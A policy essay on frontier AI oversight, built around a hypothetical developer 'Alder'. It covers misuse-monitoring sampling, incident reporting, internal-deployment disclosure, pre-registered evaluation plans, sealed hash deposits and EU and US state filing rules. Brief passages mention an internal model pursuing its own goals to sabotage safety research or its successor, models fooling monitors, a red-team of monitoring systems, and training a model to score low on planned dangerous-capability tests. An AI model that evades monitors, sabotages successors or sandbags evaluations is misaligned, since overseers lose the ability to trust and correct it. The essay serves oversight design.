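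Alder can estimate the miss rate by having staff write 200 simulated cases and mix them into the reviewers' queue. If the reviewers miss 100, the estimated miss rate is 50%, with a 95% interval of about 43% to 57%. The true rate is probably higher, because real cases may be harder to recognize than simulated ones.

The period over which reviews are spread also matters. If Alder spreads its 300,000 reviews evenly over a year, it reads only 25,000 conversations a month. It would then have about a 22% chance of catching misuse that occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations and lasts a single month, even if its reviewers recognized every case they read.

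Random sampling also cannot stop much misuse. If Alder 3 handles 50 million conversations a week, about 500 of them are cases, and a weekly sample of 300,000 would contain about three. Alder needs an automated filter on all its traffic to catch most of the others. Suppose the filter catches 80% of the cases and wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 1,000. Each week it would flag about 400 real cases and 50,000 innocent conversations. At five minutes each, checking them all would take more than 100 full-time reviewers.

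Alder could add a second automated check or make the filter stricter about what it flags, but either change would probably cause Alder to miss some real cases. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that developers define how many false alarms and missed cases they will tolerate, and that they recalibrate their thresholds on a schedule and after major changes. The random sample is still useful because it can reveal cases that the filter did not flag.

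For readers to interpret the results, Alder's plan must therefore state:

- what counts as a case, and the lowest rate of misuse that Alder wants to be able to detect, with what probability
- how many conversations reviewers will read, over what period, and how Alder will choose them
- which customers or products the sample leaves out
- what share of simulated cases the filter and the reviewers each catch, and when Alder last measured it

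### Privacy and records

Nearly all of those 300,000 conversations belong to people who have done nothing wrong. Developers can protect their privacy by studying only summaries of how people use a model, but summaries omit the details that reveal an attack. Rao and colleagues cite Clio, Anthropic's tool for analyzing usage, which cannot reliably determine a user's intent.

Alder could let software screen every conversation and show reviewers only the flagged ones and the random sample, with names and account details removed. A second person would have to approve linking any conversation to an account. This would reduce the intrusion but not end it, since people often identify themselves in what they write.

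Contracts may also limit monitoring. If Alder has promised some business customers that it will not read their conversations, its random sample will omit those conversations, however large the sample is. The plan should state what share of traffic such promises exclude and describe any other checks on that traffic.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers record their logging and retention policies, along with enough data to establish when, at what scale and in what setting people used a system. Under the code, a company must keep its information on serious incidents for at least five years, but it must decide for itself how long to keep ordinary conversations. If Alder deletes them after 30 days and learns of an attack on day 45, it may have lost the conversations that led up to it. Keeping everything for years would create a large store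 of private material that could be stolen. One compromise is to delete most text early and keep the dates, account codes and filter scores for longer.

### From a finding to a response

Alder's first draft set the alarm at ten confirmed cases in a week. That number means little without knowing how many conversations were reviewed and how they were selected. Ten cases in a random sample of 300,000 would suggest a rate of about 1 in 30,000, or 1 in 15,000 if reviewers miss half. But if a filter on all traffic finds 400 cases in a normal week, the alarm will go off every week and staff will learn to ignore it. Alder could also keep the alarm from going off by reviewing fewer conversations.

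A better rule gives a rate, such as twice the baseline, and specifies how to measure it. Alder will not have a baseline for Alder 3 in the model's first weeks, so it could start with figures from its previous model. It also needs a separate rule for individual cases, because one user with a workable plan for an attack is an emergency even if the overall rate is low.

The plan should say who responds and what authority they have. One way to satisfy the code is to give responsibility for monitoring risk to an executive who does not run research or products. A reviewer who finds usable weapon instructions might then have to alert the safety officer on call within an hour. The officer would suspend the account at once and decide within four hours whether to switch off the feature. If nobody decides in time, the feature shuts off. This default will sometimes interrupt service for innocent customers,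 but it prevents an unanswered message from leaving a dangerous feature on.

Alder has to fit these internal deadlines to the code's deadlines for serious incidents. The code's deadlines apply if the model led to the harm directly or indirectly, or if the company has reasonable grounds to suspect that it did.

| Type of incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
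| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The code's deadline starts to run when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A warning could sit unread for two weeks before then, so the plan needs its own deadline for reading warnings.

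The initial report must cover the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report includes an analysis of the causes, with the inputs and outputs involved, and any related patterns that monitoring had found. The Commission has published a form for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Developers can use the form's fields to check whether they are keeping the right records.

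### When to redo the risk assessment

Sometimes a finding undermines the case for releasing the model, and suspending an account is not enough. The code requires each Model Report to list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for release would no longer hold. These conditions link the evaluation and monitoring plans. Alder might write that its case for release depends on a misuse rate below 1 in 100,000, safeguards that block at least 95% of known attacks, and a success rate for simulated intrusions that stays under its threshold. Monitoring should measure all three.

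If one of the conditions fails, the company must update the Model Report based on a full risk assessment, though it can reuse any parts that are still sound. Other possible grounds for an update include a material change in how people use the model, better testing methods that cast doubt on the old results, and a serious incident or near miss with a similar model. Because of that last ground, Alder also has to follow what happens to its competitors' models.

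If Alder deliberately changes the model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the new assessment before it offers the change to customers. In other cases the code allows a "reasonable amount of time", and the plan should specify how many days that is and what Alder will restrict in the meantime.

A company must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's abilities, behavior and access to tools have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. In July 2026 the AI Office told the code's signatories how analyzing real use could support these assessments, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

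### Monitoring internal use

Alder's engineers may have worked with Alder 3 for months before its release. Under the code, "post-market monitoring" starts when a company puts a model on the market, so that monitoring does not cover those months. Other parts of the code do, because they require companies to run lighter tests and track serious incidents throughout a model's life. But a developer that based its monitoring plan on Measure 3.5 alone would start monitoring too late.

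The main risk from customers is misuse, while a model used inside the company may have access to the company's code, training data and the systems that train the next model. If such a model pursued goals of its own, or if someone had tampered with it, it could distort safety research or plant flaws in its successor. But the company can examine a much larger share of internal activity, because it has fewer users to watch and no customers' privacy to protect.

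*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes questions for developers to answer. It focuses on models that do privileged work, such as AI research, evaluations or maintaining important systems, including models that the public can also use. The table lists some of the questions and the risks that the paper acknowledges in answering them.

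| Category | Sample questions | Conceded risks |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models score on tests of AI research skill? How do their abilities differ from those of public models? | Competitors could learn the company's research strategy and speed up their own work; frequent testing is a burden |
| Usage | What tasks do the models do? Do they work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days? | Answers could expose valuable working methods and attract criticism of how little humans supervise |
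| Safety mitigations | What safeguards apply? Has the company tested whether a model can fool its monitors? | Details could reveal weaknesses to attackers, and poor results could harm the company's reputation |
| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid? What worrying behavior does it watch for, and how will it respond? | Companies might avoid examining themselves closely, or point to weaker rivals to justify their own practices |

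Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders in confidence. They admit that confidentiality cannot stop a regulator from disliking what it reads. They expect the burden of reporting to be modest after the first report, but they did not estimate how much staff time it would take.

Companies unwilling to answer every question are asked to prioritize four topics: the behavior the company watches for and its planned response, the difference in abilities between internal and public models, the safeguards in place, and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. The first amounts to a short monitoring plan. The last may be the most revealing, because outsiders can follow a percentage over time. It could also mislead, since an expert might approve hundreds of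 changes a day without reading them closely, so the question also covers how the experts review them.

Internal models change continuously, so there may be no natural date for a report. Charnock and colleagues propose reporting after every significant change in use, and at least every 90 days. The 90-day interval would fit the quarterly summaries California already requires. They leave others to define "significant change", but favor reporting whenever something invalidates the company's previous argument for safety. Alder could adopt that test and add some fixed triggers, such as letting a model change training code without approval.

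The proposal depends heavily on honest answers from developers. It argues that they have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later count against them. This deterrent works only if someone eventually discovers the truth, which is harder inside a company than with a product that anyone can test. In an encouraging example of outside scrutiny cited in the proposal, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

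### The plan that European law requires for other systems

Article 72 of the EU AI Act explicitly requires a monitoring plan for "high-risk AI systems", a category that includes certain biometric systems and safety components of regulated products. A frontier model such as Alder 3 would not belong to this category merely because it is powerful.

The current text, in RGPD's *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems*, requires providers to collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime so they can judge whether it still meets the act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems. They must base this monitoring on a written plan and include the plan in the system's technical documentation.

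Lawmakers weakened and delayed this model in 2026. The older wording, in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, required the Commission to issue a binding template by February 2026, including a list of what every plan must contain. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027. The same law postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

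Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) lists Article 72's monitoring duty as in force since August 2, 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check are among those postponed, so the duty seems to have little practical effect until those rules apply.

Article 72's requirement for a documented plan is still worth copying, because an authority can fairly easily check whether a company has one. But the article does not require a detection rate, an alarm level or a response deadline, so a company could formally comply with a plan that would rarely detect anything.

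The European Parliament and Council dropped the binding template because, they said, providers need flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organizations. That argument is reasonable for rules that cover many different products, but weaker for frontier models, because only a few companies make them and their products are much alike. A common template could require each of these companies to state its sample size, miss rate, alarm level and response time, but let it choose the figures.

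## Fixing the plan before the results are known

A developer that sets its own sample sizes and alarm levels and keeps them private can change them after it sees the results. If someone outside the company holds a dated copy of the plan, they can detect the change.

### What an early plan reveals

Suppose Alder 3 has a dangerous ability, and each of Alder's four tests has a 30% chance of missing it. If the tests err independently, there is a 76% chance (1 − 0.7^4) that at least one gives a reassuring result. Alder could report that test and leave out the others, and only readers who had the March plan would notice.

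A moved threshold or a favorable scoring rule is just as hard to spot from the report alone. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the rate of harmful answers depends on the scoring rule as well as the model. A strict grader will find a higher rate than a lenient one in the same transcripts. If Alder sees both results before it commits to a grader, it can pick the grader that gives the lower rate.

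Developers may also decide too late what a good result means. Kaur shows how to calculate this beforehand for a test in which the model gives no harmful answers at all. If *u* is a worrying rate of harmful answers, *s* is an acceptable rate and *n* is the number of prompts, the formula gives how many times likelier a clean result is at the acceptable rate:

strength of a clean result = [(1 − *s*) / (1 − *u*)]^*n*

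With 520 prompts, the size of the public test AdvBench, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the rate of harmful responses is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. A clean result is therefore good evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones. Kaur wants developers to register the categories of harm, the sampling method and the decision criteria before they decide whether to deploy. Readers could then tell if Alder presented a test designed for common harms as reassurance about rare ones.

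An early plan also protects an honest developer. If Alder's mark was 15 points all along, the March document is the only convincing way to show it.

### Evidence from clinical trials

Medical researchers have long faced the same temptation, because one trial may measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and much else. The primary outcome is the measure that matters most in judging the treatment. Researchers who name it only after seeing the data can choose whichever measure came out best.

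*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onward had been registered before publication, and only 2 (8%) found such a benefit. But 12 of the 25 reported a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to choose which outcome to emphasize, they might have presented almost half of the later trials as successes.

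That detail makes the explanation plausible, but it does not prove that registration caused the fall. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether later trials more often compared the new treatment with an existing drug, which would make a benefit harder to show, and found no such change. They could not rule out that better routine heart care had left less room for improvement. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials.

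Many of the later trials may also have registered partway through, though perhaps still before anyone knew the results. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it had registered before publication, and 18 of the 25 later trials in their table had received their first funding before 2000.

Comparing registered and unregistered trials of similar treatments avoids part of this problem. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, collected 322 trials from 67 meta-analyses, which pool trials of the same question. Only 74 of the trials were registered before they started or within a month afterward. The main comparison, which could use 165 trials, found larger apparent benefits in trials registered late or never. Their odds ratios, where lower means a greater benefit, were about 19% lower. The 95% interval ran from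 35% lower to 2% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. Late registration may also be more common among small or poorly run trials, which tend to exaggerate benefits.

Other studies disagree on whether registration reduces exaggerated results. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* found that trials of exercise after knee replacement showed smaller effects when they were registered in advance. But *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favor the drug as unregistered ones. Registration probably does reduce exaggeration, but by much less than the fall from 57% to 8% suggests.

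Researchers also depart from plans that they have registered. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each article with the protocol, the detailed written plan for the trial, or with the registry entry if no earlier protocol was public. If an article openly declared a change, they counted the outcome as correctly reported, so their figures cover only silent changes:

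- The articles correctly reported 74 of 97 planned primary outcomes (76%) and 55% of planned secondary outcomes.
- They included 365 new outcomes without saying that these were new, an average of more than five per trial.
- In 58 of the 67 trials, the discrepancies broke reporting guidelines that the journals were listed as endorsing.

The team sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals published none. Editors at one journal objected that planning outcomes in advance is "not an altar at which to worship", since the first plan may be wrong. But the guidelines allow changes as long as the article discloses them. Another journal replied that readers could make the comparison themselves, but this had taken the team one to seven hours per trial.

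Goldacre and colleagues showed that a public plan has little effect if nobody checks it, a problem AI developers should also expect. They did not judge whether the changes could harm patients, and they had no unregistered trials for comparison, so they could not measure what registration achieves.

### What US law requires of trials

*Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, governs most US trials of drugs and medical devices, but exempts the earliest drug trials and small feasibility studies of devices. The table lists the main rules and how they might apply to an AI developer.

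| Rule for clinical trials | Possible equivalent for Alder 3 |
|---|---|
| The sponsor registers the trial, including its primary and secondary outcomes, within 21 days after the first participant enrolls. | Alder files its tests and pass marks before the first formal run. |
| The sponsor submits the full protocol and statistical plan with the results. It may redact trade secrets, but not information that the rules require elsewhere. | Alder releases the full plan with its report, and may not redact a pass mark. |
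| The public registry keeps every earlier version of an entry. | Readers can see what Alder changed and when. |
| For a device not yet approved, the registry normally withholds the entry until approval. | A regulator holds the plan until Alder releases the model. |
| A sponsor that submits false or misleading information may face civil penalties. | Alder is liable for a false filing. |

A 21-day window to register after testing starts would be far too long for AI. A clinical trial may run for years, so a sponsor that registers three weeks into it will rarely know the outcome. But a developer can run an automated test in an afternoon and could see the results well before the deadline. An international committee of medical journal editors already has a stricter rule. Since 2005, Dechartres and colleagues explain, it has required researchers to register a trial before the first participant enrolls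 if they want to publish in its members' journals.

The public also waits a long time for the full protocol. Sponsors generally have a year to report results after they finish collecting data on the primary outcome, according to the University of Utah's *ClinicalTrials.gov Compliance Reminders* (2024). Until then, readers have only the shorter registry entry, which names the outcomes but may not explain how the researchers will analyze them.

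### Changes close to a release

AI developers have changed their rules shortly before releasing a model. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections against theft of its models. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's influence. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, according to the change log that Anthropic (2023) keeps for its Responsible Scaling Policy. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

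Anthropic called the revision minor and said it had applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, before it was sure the model needed it. Both statements may be true, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company's security would have met the older standard. If Anthropic had filed a plan in April specifying the standard for Opus 4, it would have had to explain the change for that model.

Developers also change their tests, sometimes for good reasons. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had replaced the autonomy tasks in its policy with ones it considered better. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, partly to improve elicitation, and some tests still lacked basic elicitation techniques. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed all this itself, but readers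 learned of the new tasks only after the tests were over.

OpenAI changed its release rules in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company might now release a model that posed "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". A company can't predict what its rivals will do, but its plan could specify who decides whether a rival's model counts as similar, and on what evidence.

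A developer can also change how it interprets a rule without changing the text. Critics said OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work on their own over long periods, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Two outside analysts found the wording clear, but no independent body could settle the matter before the release. OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by writing down its interpretation before it tested the model.

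None of these cases proves that a company changed a rule because of a result it had seen, but without an earlier plan for the model, that is hard to rule out. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a change log or a clear justification, so outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. Even with a good log, readers may have to compare versions to learn what a change does. In its log entry for May 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had revised its threshold for chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", but did not say whether the new threshold is easier to reach.

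Alder should copy the exact wording of its thresholds into the plan instead of referring to its framework, because the framework may change. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old policy committed it to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, which could have changed the meaning of any plan that cited only "the current policy".

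### Proposals to file AI plans early

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that developers eventually submit a risk assessment before they train a frontier model. The assessment would describe the model's expected abilities, the developer's security and its testing plans. Independent assessors could comment on it, and regulators might later gain the power to approve or refuse the training. Belfield expects the extra burden to be small because companies already plan such expensive projects carefully.

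Filing a plan before training gives a regulator the most time, but at that stage nobody knows what the model will be able to do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that high-risk organizations register their research plans with a verification authority, and acknowledges that it is similarly hard to predict where research will lead. It suggests automating the review to keep delays short. A developer that had registered its plans could hardly break a restriction by accident, so violations would be harder to excuse.

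Other proposals concern the tests themselves. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers whether a test's builders publicly registered its design, or made a "timestamped equivalent", before they finished building it. The registered design should include the criteria for selecting and excluding tasks. In a model answer by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer registers in advance, with a named third party, which scores will rule out a dangerous ability. *Reproducibility* (2025) recommends that AI journals and conferences require experiments to be registered, which they do not do now.

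Alder could combine these ideas by filing in two stages. Before training, it would file its risk scenarios, thresholds and choice of outside evaluators. After training, but before the formal tests, it would add the tasks, sample sizes and pass marks. Between the two filings, it could try out its methods on the new model, provided it used different tasks from those in the formal tests.

### Objections to fixing a plan

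Developers often keep training a model until just before release, so a plan written in March may describe a version that no longer exists in June. Alder can file its dated record of changes alongside the original plan. Goldacre and colleagues similarly disclosed a change to their own study, saying in the article that they had added two outcomes after it began. Alder can also write some changes into the plan in advance, for example by naming the tests it will repeat if training continues after May 1.

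Much safety testing is exploratory, and a tester who finds something strange should follow it up whether or not the plan mentions it. US trial sponsors have to label each outcome they report as primary, secondary, otherwise planned or "post-hoc" (chosen afterward). Alder could likewise keep separate lists of planned and open-ended tests. An alarming result from an open-ended test should be enough to delay the release, but a reassuring one should not cancel a failed planned test. Otherwise Alder could keep exploring until it found a reason to go ahead.

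A harder objection to answer is that a fixed plan lets developers train to the test. A developer wants low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, so its engineers could train the model to do badly on the planned tasks without removing the underlying ability. Hiding the plan from the public would not prevent this, because the engineers work for the company that wrote it. A better plan would fix the type, number and difficulty of the tasks, while an outside evaluator would hold a larger pool of tasks and draw from it only after receiving the final version of the model. Alder would then depend on the evaluator to choose good tasks and keep them secret.

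Registration also takes time. *Reproducibility* cites research in which scientists said registration could cause stress and lengthen projects, although on the whole they recommended it. A two-week delay matters more to a company racing its rivals than to most academics. But most of the extra work is making the same choices earlier and recording later changes.

### How a sealed deposit works

Alder may be willing to commit to its plan in March but not to show it to competitors or attackers. It can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code calculated from the file. SHA-256, a standard method, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and the code does not reveal the text.

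1. Alder saves the plan as a file and adds a long random number. Without the number, someone who guessed the wording could try every pass mark from 1 to 100 and see which one produced the published code.
2. Before testing starts, Alder sends the code to a public register that it does not control, and the register records the date.
3. Alder gives an encrypted copy of the file to a trusted third party, so that it cannot later say the file is lost.
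4. The testers do their work. If the plan changes, Alder deposits a code for the new version under the same entry.
5. On a date agreed in March, such as the day of the report, Alder releases the file and its random number to the regulator or the public.
6. Anyone who has the file calculates the code again. If it matches the code in the register, the file is the one from March.

Alder could in principle cheat by preparing two different plans with the same code, but finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts, or roughly ten billion years at a billion trillion attempts per second. Alder could much more easily deposit three plans, with marks of 10, 15 and 20 points, and reveal only the one that suits the result. The register should therefore have a single entry for each model, show how many deposits the entry contains and require Alder to open all of them. Goldacre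 and colleagues found one trial with three different sets of planned outcomes, spread over two registries and a protocol, so a single entry would be useful even for plans that are not secret.

The date proves only that the file existed by then. Alder could have run the tests secretly in February and written a plan to fit the scores. Computer logs of the first run would help rule this out. It would be better still if an outside evaluator who receives the model only after the deposit ran some of the tests.

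Redacting even one word changes the code, so a redacted plan no longer matches the original code. Alder can solve this by calculating a separate code for each section, using a different random number each time, and depositing all the codes. Later it can publish the scoring section for everyone to check and show the monitoring section only to the regulator.

Outside researchers cannot warn Alder that a test in its sealed plan is weak, because all they see in March is a 64-character hash. A trusted reader could partly make up for this. STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, lets a company leave sensitive details out of its public report if an independent body confirms that it has received them. Such a body could also read Alder's plan before it is sealed and state publicly whether every test has a pass mark.

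## Filing with regulators in Europe, California, New York and Illinois

A regulator could be the trusted reader who checks Alder's plan before testing starts. The EU, California, New York and Illinois do not require Alder to file such a plan, but they all require other documents, one of which reaches the regulator before testing begins.

Suppose Alder trains Alder 3 with more than 10^26 operations and releases it in Europe and the United States on June 28, 2028, when the delayed parts of the state laws will be in force. Alder notifies the European Commission on February 1 that the model will exceed the EU's computing threshold. Alder writes its evaluation plan in March and starts formal tests in April.

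| Regime | Document | Recipient and form | Timing for Alder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Framework | AI Office, unredacted | Alder confirms it by February 29 and sends it by March 7 |
| EU code | Model Report | AI Office, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise | June 28, or July 19 with an interim report; normally updated within six months |
| EU code | Summaries of both | Public, where needed to assess or reduce risk | No fixed date |
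| California | Framework | Public, with redactions allowed | Already online; material changes within 30 days |
| California | Transparency report | Public, with redactions allowed | By June 28 |
| California | Summary of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that Alder sets |
| New York | Framework and transparency report | Public, with redactions allowed | As in California |
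| New York | Summary of risks from internal use | State AI office, in confidence | By July 30 for April to June |
| New York | Disclosure statement (registration) | State AI office, which publishes a list of registered companies | On file before Alder develops or operates the model; renewed every two years |
| Illinois | Framework and transparency report | Public, with redactions allowed and some parts machine-readable | As in California |
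| Illinois | Summary of risks from internal use | Emergency management agency, in confidence | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule |
| Illinois | Disclosure statement | Emergency management agency, which publishes a list of registered companies | On file before Alder develops or operates the model; renewed every year |
| Illinois | Auditor's report | Public, attorney general and emergency management agency, redacted | Within 30 days after Alder receives it |

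Alder could satisfy all three states with one framework and one system card, and could send them much the same quarterly summary.

### What the AI Office sees

Under the European Commission's code of practice, a company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. To confirm it, the company gets whatever approvals its own rules require. It must then give the AI Office the full text within five business days. Alder's framework reaches the AI Office in early March, before the formal tests. If Alder had notified the Commission only in June, the framework could have arrived as little as a week before release.

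The AI Office therefore knows Alder's thresholds in March, but it may not learn which tests Alder chose until it receives the Model Report, which is due by release day. Alder may send the report up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers Alder to be acting in good faith and Alder sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must justify the release and describe anything that changes the wider risk landscape, such as a much more efficient training method. It need not include the full test results or explain how Alder scored them, so the public could be using Alder 3 for three weeks before the AI Office sees those details.

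The AI Office can also ask for records. Alder must keep a detailed description of its evaluations, including their "results and strategies", for at least 10 years after release, and keep track of its key decisions about risk. A dated plan would fit in these records, but a request made after release would come too late to improve the tests Alder has already run.

The code does require one advance disclosure. Each Model Report must describe in general terms how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, how future versions may differ and which new safeguards it intends to add. Signatories and the AI Office treat this information as subject to change. Alder's June report will therefore include some information about the successor to Alder 3, and a list of planned tests would be a modest addition.

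### Companies outside the code, and enforcement

By August 2025, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the filing duties described here. Meta declined to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

A company that declines to sign the code must still, under the act, evaluate its most capable models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It also has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the company compare its measures with the code's and explain the gaps, and warns it to expect more requests for information. The company has more freedom over the form of its documents, but it has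 no fixed list of what will satisfy the regulator.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code is voluntary, so the fines are for breaches of the act. For signatories, the Commission has said it will focus on whether they follow the code. Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

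### What the states receive

The enacted text of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists ten topics for a framework. A large frontier developer must describe how it:

- draws on national, international and industry standards
- sets its thresholds and assesses models against them
- applies safeguards based on the results
- reviews the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
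- uses outside assessors
- revises the framework
- secures unreleased models against theft and tampering
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- makes sure that its staff carry out these processes
- manages risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

A developer can cover every topic without naming a test it will run on its next model. The transparency report is more specific, but it is due only at release. It includes the risk summaries and basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions.

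The quarterly summaries, which cover only internal use, are the only routine filing about risk that California officials receive and the public does not. A developer can replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing. New York allows a different schedule only if its office agrees. New York's guidance makes each summary due within 30 days after the quarter ends, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Before release, Alder's staff probably use Alder 3 most heavily between April and June. New York may not receive the summary for those months until July 30, a month after the public gets the model.

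The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. They cover the same topics, but New York requires a description "in detail", which might give its officials grounds to reject a vague framework that California would accept.

New York's main addition is registration. The amended act, in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a license, but nobody has to judge whether the company is safe. The statement must identify the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts. Officials can use it to reach the company when a model causes trouble, but it does not cover how the company tested the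 model.

The Illinois General Assembly copied the registration rule and made renewal annual. Its act does not require frameworks or audits until January 2028, but it sets no separate start date for transparency reports, so these seem to be due when the act takes effect in January 2027. For a year, developers in Illinois would have to summarize assessments made under frameworks that the state does not yet require. This should cause little trouble, because California already requires companies of that size to have a framework.

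The regimes differ more on incident reporting. Suppose someone steals Alder 3 in August. Under the EU code, Alder must report the theft within five days of learning that its model was involved. In all three states, theft of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, so state officials might not hear about it until someone used the stolen copy to hurt people. Alder would then have 72 hours to report in New York and Illinois, and 15 days in California. If it discovered an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours in any of the three states.

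### What each regulator can demand

| Regime | Access to unredacted text | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Framework and Model Report as a matter of routine; other records on request | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | No provision in SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York | No provision yet; the state office may consider requiring frameworks | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
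| Illinois | The private auditor, but not the state | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

In California, Alder must keep the unredacted framework for five years, but SB 53 does not require it to hand over the text when an official asks. The attorney general would have to use general investigative powers or gather evidence in a lawsuit. Either route probably requires some suspicion, and the grounds for that suspicion may be in the redacted passage.

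New York legislators first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act. It would have required large developers to give unredacted safety protocols to the state's homeland security division and the attorney general, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. It would also have required yearly independent audits. The state dropped both requirements when it brought its law into line with California's.

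New York can still restore part of this. The new office may adopt rules to implement the act, and it may "consider" further reporting requirements, including that developers send it their frameworks. The examples also mention "sharing plans and protocols", though the punctuation makes it unclear whether this covers only plans for after an incident. The act permits redaction when a developer "publishes" a document, so a framework sent privately to the office might have to be complete, though developers would probably contest that reading. Of the three states, New York has the clearest route to an early filing rule without a new statute.

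In Illinois, the auditor Alder hires may read everything, while the state is entitled only to a redacted copy of the audit report. But if officials hold an unredacted report, the act exempts it from public-records requests, so legislators evidently foresaw that officials might obtain one.

The penalties differ just as much. If Alder has $20 billion in annual revenue, it takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine would be about $600 million. State penalties could add up over several violations, and Alder could lose customers over a public lawsuit, but a company that feared only the fine would have little reason to delay a profitable release.

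The state laws also penalize a developer for failing to follow its own framework, so a developer can reduce its exposure by promising less. But Alder could use the same rule to make its promise credible, without regulators having to write a new one. If its framework said, "We will deposit a dated evaluation plan before formal testing of every frontier model", skipping the deposit would expose it to a civil penalty in California.

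### How heavy the reporting load is

Companies have complained mainly about Europe. When Google agreed to sign the code in July 2025, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that slowing approvals or exposing trade secrets could hold back European AI. Meta objected more broadly that the code went beyond the act.

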